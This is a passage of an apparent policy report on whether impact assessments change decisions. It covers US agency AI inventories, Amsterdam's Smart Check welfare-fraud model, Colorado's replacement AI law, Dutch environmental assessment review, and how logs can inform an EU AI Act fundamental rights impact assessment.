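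The deadline had some effect. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports answers and inventory changes from agencies it contacted. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short of the requirements. Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to development. The safeguards rule may have stopped these systems, but the agencies did not explain what was wrong with them, and any moved back to development can return.

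Other agencies reclassified uses of AI as not high-impact, which exempted them from the safeguards. The Department of Energy did this for two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, both involving Microsoft's Copilot, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. Both agencies may have been correct, since office software is seldom used to decide anyone's rights, but the agency that decides whether a use is high-impact is also the one that would have to carry out the safeguards.

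The new definition makes this easier. The Biden administration's rule covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while the Trump administration's covers AI that is the "principal basis" for one. Brookings could match about 1,000 uses across the two years and found that agencies had downgraded 32, including nine used by the Justice Department for law enforcement. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies put 110 uses into a separate category for systems presumed high-impact but found not to be. Almost any system that sends a score to an official could qualify for this exemption, because the agency can say the official makes the decision even if the official accepts every score.

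OMB lets an agency waive a safeguard that would seriously impede its work, but FedScoop found hardly any waivers in use. The one it describes, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, covered an independent review, not an impact assessment. Missing information is far more common. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had posted no update when FedScoop published its article. By then, Homeland Security was using Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph people and identify them by face. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that several Justice Department bodies had not finished the required assessments.

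Auditors have begun to examine the inventories, with mixed results. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses, and in September 2026 its inspector general told it to classify its AI uses better (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that Homeland Security's inventory contained the required information. But *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that the entries give little detail about how well the immigration enforcement tools perform.

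### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

In 2019 Amsterdam began to design Smart Check, a model to help decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Investigations can mean handing over bank statements or an unannounced home visit, and more than half found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more real errors. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) republishes a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, for which the city shared several versions of the model and data on its results.

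Smart Check was trained on about 3,400 past investigations and computed a risk score from 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. Its designers left out nationality and sex and chose a type of model whose workings people can follow. The city tested it for bias and carried out a human rights assessment. It also consulted its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved.

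Amsterdam's Participation Council, a panel of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, heard a detailed presentation on the project in late 2021 and in March 2022 advised the city to stop it. Its members wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data in this way was "disproportionate". They also objected to the use of applicants' year of birth. The city did not follow the advice to stop, but according to its project account on openresearch.amsterdam, the developers removed variables that could discriminate.

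The panel therefore changed the design but not the decision to go ahead, as is the case with most environmental consultations. De Koning, who managed the pilot, thought there was "too much emotion" in the group for it ever to agree. But the group's argument about proportion was based on calculation as well as emotion, and no adjustment to the model could answer it.

The first test, in May 2022, showed why the definition of bias matters. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model wrongly flagged 13.7% of all Dutch applicants and 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants, so a non-Dutch applicant was about 30% more likely to face a needless investigation. But among the people it flagged, the model was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch, so by that measure it was biased against the Dutch. Both results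 are correct, and they differ because the model flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and only 35% of Dutch ones.

The city chose the first measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The choice is defensible but political, and an entry such as "bias test completed" would not show it. To reduce the gap, the developers changed how much weight the model gave to past cases, depending on whether the applicant had a Western nationality. In the next test the gap had almost disappeared, but it had grown for parents, a group nobody had tried to protect.

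| | Wrongly flagged more often, by nationality | Wrongly flagged more often, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Model after reweighting | Almost no gap | Men |
| Live pilot, 2023 | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Before the pilot, the city wrote in the national Dutch Algorithm Register that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and was better than staff at picking out applications worth investigating. The entry was specific and reflected the tests the city had run. Someone writing a fundamental rights assessment that spring could have made the same claims in good faith.

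The pilot ran on nearly 1,600 real applications and contradicted the first claim, because bias reappeared, mostly against the opposite groups. Accounts of the second claim conflict. The city's project page reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly led to more investigations and was barely more likely than caseworkers to find a real problem. The Lighthouse account deserves more weight because it comes with data and a published method, although the city supplied the counts. Lighthouse suspects that the city set the flagging threshold too low, which would have been easy to correct, but the new bias was harder to explain.

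Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. That month an outside adviser, Hans de Zwart, had also recommended ending it, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Smart Check is strong evidence that assessment can stop a system, if assessment includes a live trial. The city had decided in advance what the pilot would measure. The person who received the results had the power to end the project and expected public criticism if the model proved biased. The documents written before the pilot had not led anyone in charge to stop. Groot Wassink's reason for stopping was close to one the panel had given 20 months earlier, so the city might have saved much of the money by listening to the panel, though it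 would not then have learned that its caseworkers were biased too.

### Trials and interviews

Researchers have also studied trials of assessments that were not yet required by law. In an early trial, published in 2021, ten European AI companies tested a draft assessment procedure for Open Loop, a policy-testing programme backed by Facebook. The companies found the exercise useful and asked for more detailed guidance. Because they were volunteers, and the sponsor had its own interest in the coming law, the trial shows that willing companies can do an assessment but doesn't show what reluctant ones would do.

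The Dutch government took a different approach with the IAMA, a human rights assessment for algorithms that Utrecht University developed for the interior ministry in 2021. Officials, lawyers, data specialists and managers discuss why they want the algorithm, what data it will use, how staff will use its output, and whether it restricts anyone's fundamental rights. The discussion of rights also covers whether the goal justifies the restriction and whether a milder measure would do, neither of which Article 27 of the AI Act requires. Utrecht researchers later guided 15 of these assessments in public bodies and reported that much of the value came from getting colleagues with different jobs to talk to one another. Their finding is direct evidence about the deliberative function, although they were judging an instrument their own university had designed.

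Few organisations seem to hold such discussions on their own. For *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed providers and deployers of AI in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits between summer 2024 and early 2025. None assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks, and some tested for bias. The European Data Protection Supervisor had found a similar gap in data protection impact assessments.

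FRA also found that people sometimes disagreed about whether the same system was high-risk. The AI Act exempts a system on its high-risk list if it does not materially influence a decision, for example because it does only preparatory work. The provider is the first to judge whether the exemption applies. FRA's example is software that analyses an asylum seeker's speech to help determine where the person comes from. A provider could call this preparatory, but an uncorrected error could lead to someone being denied asylum. The exemption has the same weakness as the American "principal basis" test, and an exempted system does not need a FRIA. The interviews took place soon after the Act was adopted, when many people were waiting for guidance, so practice may have improved since.

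### Colorado's repeal and the case against assessment

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have made companies assess high-risk AI for discrimination before using it in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. On 14 May 2026, weeks before the law was due to take effect, the governor signed a replacement. The new law drops the impact assessments, the risk management programmes and the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

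The replacement instead gives people rights after a decision. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a company must tell people that it uses such a system. If the outcome is bad for them, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language, and they can ask to have wrong data corrected and the decision reviewed by a person. Developers and deployers must keep records for at least three years. The law covers tools that only assist a decision if their output has more than a trivial influence on the result, so it includes some systems that the federal "principal basis" test would miss.

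These duties start on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date on 20 November, but a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay them, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The state published draft rules in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least another year on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, because the attorney general had promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

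The policy analyst Dean Ball, who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, had argued against the earlier kind of law. Ball objected that such laws deter useful adoption, because a small employer has to pay for the assessment before it knows whether the software helps, and may decide to keep its old methods. He also argued that they presume guilt, because a business must show in advance that its software will not discriminate, even though discrimination is already illegal and nobody has accused the business of it.

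Amsterdam's experience partly supports the first objection. After dropping Smart Check, the city went back to caseworkers it knew to be biased. A rule that applies only to a new method can keep a worse old one in use. But this also supports testing both methods, and Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' bias only because it was building a model to replace them. No one knows how many businesses an assessment duty would deter, and Colorado's first law expired too early to show this.

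One reply to the second objection comes from American civil rights practice. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer may not use a test that disproportionately excludes Black applicants unless the test is related to the job, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Federal guidelines issued in 1978 told employers to keep records of their hiring by race and sex. Under a rule of thumb in the guidelines, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 50% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the ratio is 0.6, and the employer should find out why. Keeping such records is not an accusation of discrimination, and it is necessary because a rejected applicant knows only their own result. The same was true of the women whom Smart Check wrongly flagged.

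The reply is a stronger argument for measuring outcomes than for writing a long document before launch. It justifies counting who gets flagged, hired or refused, as New York City's bias audits of hiring software require, but it does not show that a written forecast adds much. Its legal basis has also weakened, since in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In Colorado, a rejected applicant will be able to obtain an explanation of one decision, but someone will have to compare many decisions to find a pattern.

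## Why do assessments turn into paperwork, and what has prevented it?

Planning authorities, government departments and technology companies have produced vague assessments under many different laws, so one badly drafted law cannot be the whole explanation. The causes that sociologists and planning researchers have proposed include how organisations respond to any outside demand, and who writes the assessment, when, and for whom. Most of the exceptions are cases where someone outside the project could check the work and cause trouble if it was poor.

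### Adopting the form

*Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, argues that organisations adopt the structures people expect of a well-run organisation because they have to look legitimate to those they depend on, such as funders and regulators. This is why organisations of the same kind have such similar departments and procedures, even where these contribute little to the work. If the structures get in the way of daily work, managers keep the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. A city could appoint an AI ethics officer and file every form on time while its purchasing team went on choosing software by price and delivery date. This can happen without cynicism, since the officer may work hard on each form and the buyers may be glad that someone is taking care of ethics. Decoupling is easier to keep up if nobody inspects closely,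 because an inspector who compared the form with the purchase would see that the form had no effect on it.

The legal sociologist Lauren Edelman extended this idea to the courts. American civil rights law banned discrimination at work but gave little detail on what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with written policies, complaint procedures and equal opportunity offices, which personnel managers and lawyers promoted as protection against lawsuits. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues analysed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated the existence of such structures as a sign of fair treatment, especially when the worker bringing the case had little power. The structures employers created thus helped to shape how courts applied the law to them.

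The same could happen with the FRIA, because Article 27 does not specify how thorough a description of risks must be. If most deployers submit similar paragraphs, an authority may come to treat them as the standard. But this is avoidable. British judges rejected the police's equality assessment of facial recognition, and French judges rejected La Poste's risk map, and in both cases they examined more than the document itself.

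In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described a related problem in Britain, where auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals and universities. Auditors could not directly observe some of the things they had to check, such as good teaching, so they checked whether the university had a system for monitoring its teaching. Universities learned to produce the records that auditors wanted.

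The National Audit Office (2009) found that a new form for assessing proposed regulations in Britain had led some officials to supply only the information it asked for, instead of analysing a range of proposals. Sixty percent of the assessments gave either the costs or the benefits as £0, which a check for empty boxes would not have flagged. The auditors accepted that £0 might sometimes be right, but about a fifth gave no justification for it.

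### Who writes, when and for whom

Fear of litigation may make some assessments far too long and others far too bland. It pushes American agencies to include everything, as in the statement on the Utah railway. *Environmental Impact Assessment: Challenges and Opportunities* (Ortolano and Shepherd, 1995) reported that assessment in the United States had often become an exercise in producing legally adequate documents. A company assessing its own product has an incentive to leave things out, because a frank sentence about a known danger could help someone who later sues. *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) predicts that companies' wish to avoid liability will be one of the main obstacles to honest early assessment.

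Assessments can come too late to change much, even when everyone acts sensibly. According to Ortolano and Shepherd, sponsors usually wait until a project is well defined and likely to get funding, since an assessment of a project that never goes ahead is wasted money. By then its planners are already arguing for it, which is one reason environmental assessments mostly fine-tune projects. Earlier decisions may also have excluded the best alternative. A programme to control floods with dams rules out flood-proofing houses before anyone assesses a particular dam, and a city that signs a contract for a scoring system has ruled out hiring more caseworkers. Van Buuren and Nooteboom (2009), in *Evaluating strategic environmental assessment in the Netherlands*, studied two assessments of Dutch plans and concluded that their effectiveness depended on when and how they were built into the planning.

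The sponsor usually also pays the assessor. A consultant who hopes for another contract has reason not to upset the client, and the client may see the draft before any official does. A 1999 review, which *25 years of the UK EIA System* uses as its baseline, listed this among the weaknesses of British practice, along with weak quality control by hundreds of separate authorities. Selbst expects independent assessors of AI to have the same difficulty, because they would depend on the industry for fees and on a reputation for being friendly to it. It is hard to measure how much payment softens a report, because there is no second report, by an assessor the sponsor didn't pay, to compare it with. BSR did criticise Facebook, its client, over Myanmar, but UN investigators had already made the harm public.

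### Analysts inside the agency

Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984) explains how NEPA could change what agencies did even though it left the final decision to them. Taylor studied the US Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and maintains waterways. NEPA forced both to hire people who could write environmental statements. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025) argues that an agency of civil engineers that has to study fish will have to hire fisheries scientists, who probably care about fish.

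In Taylor's account, these analysts and the agency's outside critics depended on each other. The analysts would have had little power on their own over the engineers who ran the projects, but outsiders could read the statement, have their own experts check it, and sue. An analyst could therefore warn an engineer that a weak chapter would not survive a challenge, and that changing the dam now would be cheaper than defending it later. The outsiders needed the analysts because the agency held most of the data, and the statement made some of it public.

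Ortolano and Shepherd report that in the 1970s the US Army Corps of Engineers set up environmental units in more than 35 district and division offices and hired several hundred specialists. Many spent their time writing impact statements, but some learned to influence the engineers, and a few used office politics to stop or change harmful projects. Bamberger and Mulligan found a similar combination of inside experts and outside critics at the Department of Homeland Security.

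In *Structure and Process*, Shapiro (2017) found that where an agency puts its analysts also affects how they do their analysis. The study drew on interviews with 16 specialists in environmental assessment and 16 in cost-benefit analysis, who between them had worked on more than a thousand analyses.

Taylor's evidence comes from a period when American courts were demanding and the environmental movement was growing. If his account is right, analysts will lose influence now that the Supreme Court has told judges to defer to agencies. The account also implies that hiring experts will improve privacy and AI assessments, which outsiders can seldom read, less than environmental ones. But fear of a critical reader can do harm. Legal Planet points out that an agency may avoid useful work, such as managing forests to reduce fire risk, because it would first have to write a full statement.

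### Six kinds of control

The Stanford engineer Leonard Ortolano used the term "control mechanism" for whatever makes a sponsor carry out an assessment properly. *Progressing quality control in environmental impact assessment beyond legislative compliance*, by Bond, Fischer and Fothergill, sets out the six types he identified in 1993.

| Control | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | A central body sets the requirements | The rules that the US Council on Environmental Quality issued in 1978 and has now withdrawn |
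| Judicial | Courts decide whether the sponsor followed the procedure | The *Calvert Cliffs* ruling on nuclear plants |
| Evaluative | A central body appraises the assessment and advises the decision-maker | The Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment |
| Professional | Planners and assessors follow standards set by their profession | China's licences for assessors |
| Development aid | A lender demands an assessment before funding a project | World Bank requirements for projects it finances |
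| Direct public and agency | Citizens or other agencies apply pressure outside these channels | Opposition to Hydro-Québec's dams |

Procedural control is weak if a project's sponsor can decide whether the rules apply. In Australia, the minister proposing a federal project decided whether it needed a full statement. Ortolano and Shepherd report that between 1975 and 1985 ministers asked for fewer than ten statements a year, or 4% of the proposals considered significant. In Brazil, officials exempted a highway between Rio de Janeiro and its airport, partly so it would be ready for the UN's 1992 conference on the environment.

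China has allowed only licensed assessors to practise since 1986, and Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, has required certification since 1989. Britain has a voluntary Quality Mark, for which consultancies pay their professional institute a yearly fee. Bond, Fischer and Fothergill consider the scheme a worthwhile, cheap alternative to a state body. They acknowledge that their data came from the institute, which earns money from the scheme. Fothergill worked there and Bond sat on the scheme's review panel, so an outside evaluation would be more convincing.

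Public pressure can change an organisation more deeply. In the late 1970s, Hydro-Québec, Quebec's power company, added environmental statements to dams it had already planned. After its projects met strong resistance in the 1980s, it began assessing them during planning, and by the early 1990s it had a vice-presidency for the environment. In Taiwan, the public ridiculed an assessment that gave a numerical rating to the scenery a dam on the Liwu River would destroy. After a second, independent assessment and a review of the economics, the government stopped the dam and made the area a national park.

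### The Dutch commission

The Netherlands has the best-known system of evaluative control. *EIA/SEA quality review in the Netherlands* (Laeven, 2012) describes the Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment as an independent expert body, founded in 1987 and with a basis in law, whose advice is not binding. Dutch judges nevertheless often rely on the commission's opinion when someone challenges an assessment report. For each case, the commission assembles experts with no stake in the project, who can advise on what the assessment should cover and later on whether the report is good enough.

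The Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment's *Annual report 2015* records important shortcomings in 66% of the reports it reviewed that year, up from 63% in 2014. Many lacked information on protected nature areas or failed to describe a greener alternative. In about half of the reviews, the authority added the missing information and sent the report back before deciding, which is evidence that independent review improves reports. But after almost three decades of reviews, two-thirds of the reports still arrived with serious gaps, so expecting a review had not led authors to write complete ones.

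It is less clear that the commission makes assessments more effective. In *The Effectiveness of EIA as an Instrument for Environmental Governance*, Arts and colleagues (2012) compared the Netherlands with Britain, which has no such body, by reviewing the literature and surveying professionals. They found assessment about equally effective in bringing environmental concerns into decisions in both countries, and could not explain why the difference was so small. *25 years of the UK EIA System* reports that 42% of the survey's 181 British respondents said the main effect of assessment on decisions was limited changes to projects, 13% said extensive changes, and about 2% said it had no effect.

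The commission may still improve assessments despite the equal ratings, because the surveys measured opinions, and a Dutch planner who is used to expert reviews may expect more from an assessment than a British one does. But a comparison of the Netherlands with Denmark, which relied more on its political system to control quality, also found little relation between a country's controls and how people rated the quality and effectiveness of its assessments. The controls were strongly related only to people's views on whether a report had the right scope.

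Runhaar, Gommers and colleagues (2019) report in *The effectiveness of environmental assessment in Flanders* that practitioners in Flanders, the Netherlands, Britain and Denmark all named the legal requirement as the main reason assessment works. *Environmental assessment in The Netherlands*, based on a survey of 443 people and 20 interviews, found that people saw assessment mainly as a legal obligation but still rated it as reasonably effective. Assessment can therefore have some influence even when people regard it as a formality.

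### What streamlining removed

Governments, including the Dutch, have often cut assessments back to save time. From 2010, Dutch law required the commission's advice in fewer cases, and since 2014 authorities have had to pay for it. The commission's compulsory reports fell from 187 in 2013 to 71 in 2015.

*Impact assessment* (Bond, Pope and colleagues, 2013) examined about five years of such changes in Canada, Britain, South Africa and Western Australia. Canada's 2012 law cut the number of federal assessments from about 6,000 a year to about 20. The old law had covered nearly every federal project, so many of the assessments eliminated were probably minor. But the new law also limited who could take part and required sponsors to finish a design before the assessment began, so assessments had to start late. One study had found that federal reviews mostly met the government's preferred timetable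 before the law changed.

Governments in England and Western Australia saved time by removing public involvement, although hearings and objections are a main source of information that the sponsor lacks. England removed an early round of consultation on local land-use plans, so residents first saw a plan when it was nearly finished. In 2010, Western Australia abolished two kinds of appeal. Anyone could lodge one for $10, and an independent official would then examine the objection.

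Bond, Pope and colleagues did not test whether assessments became less effective, and they note that better practice may have made up for the losses. In Western Australia, for example, mining companies had built up large environmental departments and were considering the environment earlier in their planning. These departments might outlast the rules that encouraged companies to create them, at least for a while.

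### Can assessments of algorithms still be useful?

Selbst applies this kind of organisational theory to algorithmic impact assessments by private companies. These assessments are meant to make developers consider harm early, and to create a record that helps others hold them to account and lets lawmakers learn what works. Regulators depend on the companies for both, because the companies have the information and expertise. Selbst therefore expects the first aim to be hard to achieve in the short term, since companies will interpret their duties in ways that protect profits and limit liability.

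Selbst is more hopeful about the second aim, because it does not need every company to comply fully. Suppose 30 of 100 makers of hiring software keep good records of how they tested for bias. A regulator could compare those tests, find out which ones catch real problems, and write better rules. Companies would also need staff who can do the tests, and over time those staff might make accountability a normal part of engineering. To encourage this, Selbst wants regulators to learn how developers work, ask for information at natural pauses in development, and build on the field's emerging documentation standards.

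The argument is plausible, and the Army Corps is a good precedent for the part about staff. But outside critics could read the Corps analysts' work, whereas outsiders may never see a company's assessment. The 30 companies with good records are also unlikely to be typical, since companies have less reason to keep records when they have more to hide. And if regulators adopt the industry's own documentation standards, they risk letting the regulated organisations define compliance, as Edelman described. Selbst recognises part of this danger and advises regulators to look for social harms that the field's own research overlooks.

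Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, makes the more basic objection that laws built on risk assessment usually assume a technology should go ahead and only needs adjusting, so they have difficulty with harms to dignity or autonomy that no adjustment removes. Kaminski wants lawmakers to use other tools as well, including bans and liability. The better records Selbst argues for would not solve this problem, because a company can document a system thoroughly without considering whether it should exist.

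### Conditions that have helped

Six conditions recur in the cases where assessment had some effect. They tend to occur together, as inside experts and outside critics did at Homeland Security, so it is hard to credit the effect to any one of them. The ratings in the table refer to the evidence that a condition changes designs or decisions, unless they mention documents.

| Condition | Strongest supporting evidence | Contrary evidence | How firm |
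|---|---|---|---|
| **Early timing** | About half of the Danish projects changed before the formal application; Google restricted its celebrity tool before launch | Amsterdam stopped its welfare model only after a late live trial, having gone ahead despite earlier advice | Fairly firm, from many case studies |
| **Internal expertise** | The Army Corps' new specialists changed some projects; Homeland Security assessed its radio chips far better than the State Department did | Atomic Energy Commission boards could ignore their own staff's statements until a court intervened | Moderate; few agencies studied, most of them under outside pressure |
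| **Independent review** | About half of the Dutch commission's reviews in 2015 led authorities to add missing information | Professionals rated Dutch and British assessment about equally effective | Firm for better documents, weak for different decisions |
| **Publicity** | Readers in Shenzhen noticed that a published report closely resembled one for another port | Large platforms' published risk reports remained vague for several rounds | Moderate for exposing faults, weak for curing them |
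| **Enforceable consequence** | *Calvert Cliffs* made agencies consider their statements; TikTok withdrew its rewards when the Commission threatened to suspend them | Fear of lawsuits encourages very long documents; the British government closed the Independent Living Fund after first losing in court | The firmest of the six, though often limited to procedure |
| **Participation** | Public hearings produced more than 80% of the points of discussion in the Danish cases | Most changes during the formal Danish process were minor; Amsterdam rejected its panel's advice to stop | Firm for finding new issues, weak for changing the main decision |

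## How much of a fundamental rights assessment can be drawn from logs?

Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) to cover six elements. Logs can supply almost all of one, which is how often and over what period the deployer uses the system. They can supply parts of four others, but nothing on what the deployer will do if harm occurs. Software that links the logs to case files can also compute figures that few written assessments contain, such as how often a system wrongly flags people from different groups. But a deployer has to finish the FRIA before it first uses the system, when it has no logs of its own.

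### What the AI Act requires systems to log

Article 12 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially. They must also help providers monitor the system after selling it and deployers monitor it in use.

The Act lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that search a crowd for wanted faces. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up Act, those systems must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For a benefits system, the provider largely decides which events are relevant enough to log. The system might record every score but not the facts behind it, or record that a caseworker overruled it but not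 why. A city should check which fields the system records before signing the contract, because nobody can recover missing ones later.

Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and insurers keep them with the records that financial services law requires. The city will hold the logs if it runs the software on its own servers. If the software runs in the provider's cloud, the provider may hold them, and the city's access may depend on the contract. The instructions for use must explain, "where relevant", how a deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs.

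Six months is a short time for this purpose. Suppose the system flags a claim in January, a caseworker stops the payments in February, and a tribunal restores them in September. If the city deleted the January logs in July, it may no longer be able to tell what caused the mistake. An investigator could still read how the system was supposed to work, because the provider has to keep its technical documentation for ten years, but that documentation wouldn't record what the system did with this claim.

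### From log entries to a draft

To assess the city's housing-benefit system, software would first collect the log entries for a fixed period, along with the model's version and settings. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that automated compliance is inevitable because a system may change before human assessors finish checking it. The software would need complete, up-to-date information, with some proof that it is accurate. If a relevant fact is missing, the software may approve a system that breaks the rules. Proof is hardest to get when an outside supplier holds the data and keeps it confidential, which Marino and Lane treat as an open problem. Their argument is stronger for technical requirements such as accuracy than for a FRIA, which requires judgements about harm that a program cannot simply read from a log.

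The software then has to link each entry to what happened next. The log may show that the system flagged a claim, but the result of the investigation is in the city's case files, complaints may be in another database, and a tribunal holds the appeal decisions. Linking these records is easy if they share a claim number, but without one, a complaint that gives only the claimant's name may not be counted. If a claimant gives up instead of appealing, the flag looks correct even if it was wrong.

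Once it has linked the records, the software can compute rates for each group, such as the share of claims flagged and the share of flags that proved wrong. It then has to connect these rates to rights. A difference between groups may bear on the right to non-discrimination, and a stopped payment may bear on the right to social assistance. In *HH4AI*, Ceravolo, Damiani and colleagues propose doing this in stages: an overview of the system, a checklist of rights, and a detailed assessment of only the impacts that pass the earlier filters. This saves work, but if someone wrongly excludes a right at the checklist stage, it never gets a detailed assessment, however much data the city has.

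The Commission has published a method for EU-funded AI researchers that, unlike some others, uses no numerical scores. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that it rates likelihood and severity separately for each right, on four levels, and does not average across rights. A low risk to privacy therefore cannot cancel out a high risk of discrimination. Logs can help with rating likelihood, since they show how often something happened. They help much less with severity, because ten wrongly stopped payments look the same in a log whether or not the claimants had savings.

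Next, the software puts the figures and ratings into the template, and a language model can write the sentences around them. A person who knows the benefits office then has to check the draft against the underlying counts. A sudden rise in flags in March might mean that the system became harsher, or only that a software update recorded every claim twice. After launch, the software can repeat the calculation every month and alert the city when, say, a group's flag rate moves by two percentage points. It should save each version separately, so that updates do not overwrite what the city wrote before launch.

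### The six elements, one by one

The table shows what the logs of a running benefits system could contribute, assuming the provider chose to record the fields listed.

| FRIA element | Useful log fields | From logs | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Processes in which the deployer uses the system | Time and order of each step, model version, staff role | Partly supplied | The purpose, and what caseworkers do outside the software |
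| (b) Period and frequency of use | Dates, number of claims scored | Supplied | The planned end date |
| (c) People and groups affected | Claim type, age band, district | Partly supplied | Characteristics the city does not record; partners and children; people who never apply |
| (d) Specific risks of harm | Scores, flags, errors, signals behind each score | Partly supplied | Results of investigations, severity, harms that no field covers |
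| (e) Human oversight | Reviewer, time spent on the case, overruled scores | Partly supplied | Training, workload, and whether staff feel free to disagree |
| (f) Measures if harm occurs | None | Absent | Who can stop the system, how claimants complain, what compensation they get |

Logs are often better evidence of how human oversight works than a written description. A manager may believe that caseworkers study every flag, while the log shows that they close most cases within 40 seconds and overrule the system in 1% of them. But caseworkers could rarely overrule the system because it is usually right or because they have stopped checking. To find out which, someone has to examine a sample of cases or ask the caseworkers.

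### A worked example

Suppose the city's system screens 10,000 claims, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. Caseworkers investigate every flagged claim.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims screened | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Claims flagged | 400 (5%) | 200 (10%) |
| Flags that proved right | 200 (50%) | 80 (40%) |
| Flags that proved wrong | 200 | 120 |
| People wrongly flagged per 1,000 claims | 25 | 60 |

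The system flags group B at 2.0 times the rate of group A, a difference of 5 percentage points. To estimate how much of this could be chance, the software can compute a 95% interval:

difference ± 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 8,000 + 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 2,000)

The interval runs from about 3.6 to 6.4 points, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. But if the software makes 20 such comparisons where no real differences exist, about one will look significant on average. An assessment should therefore report how many comparisons the software made, along with the ones that stood out.

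The two groups differ more in wrong flags than in total flags. A claimant in group B is 2.4 times as likely as one in group A to face a needless investigation. The figures also depend on when the city computes them. If a tribunal later overturns 20 of the 80 flags in group B that seemed right, the number of people wrongly flagged rises from 60 to 70 per 1,000.

The city can't tell whether group B's claims contain more errors, as a defender of the system might argue. Caseworkers found 40 errors per 1,000 claims in group B and 25 in group A, but they checked only the claims the system flagged, so nobody knows how many errors it missed in the other 9,400. The city could estimate this by investigating a random sample of those claims, but that would mean investigating people whom nobody had any reason to suspect.

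The rates also don't show why the gap exists. If the log records which signals raised each score, software might find that 70 of the 120 wrong flags in group B involved a second address. But it would probably still take a caseworker or a tenants' group to recognise that the people with second addresses were separated parents.

### What no log shows

When a caseworker suspends a payment for five weeks, the log may contain only the start and end dates. It will not show that the claimant skipped meals, borrowed at high interest or got an eviction notice. The city could capture some of this hardship by linking the claim to records of rent arrears. But it would then be collecting more data about people it had already wrongly suspected, and would still miss anyone who paid the rent by going without something else.

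The logs have no record of people who never applied. Some may have heard that the system flags families like theirs and decided not to risk an investigation. Applications could fall for this reason, or because rents had fallen or more people had found work. To find out which, the city would have to survey people outside the benefits system or ask the organisations that advise them.

Better data would not settle whether the screening is justified. The city must still judge whether catching 40 errors justifies 60 needless investigations per 1,000 claims. That depends on how much money the city recovers, how intrusive an investigation is, and whether it is fair for one group to bear more of the burden. Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to the city's welfare-fraud model on these grounds before there was any live data.

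Logs also describe only the system the city chose. They cannot show what would have happened with a simpler form, more caseworkers or random checks, unless the city tried those too. An assessment based only on logs is likely to suggest adjusting the threshold or removing a signal, because those are the changes the logs contain data on.

### The limits on using group data

To make the table above, the city has to know which group each claimant belongs to. EU data protection law specially protects data about ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, among other things. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data, in exceptional cases, to detect and correct bias. Since July 2026, under the new Article 4a, deployers can do so too.

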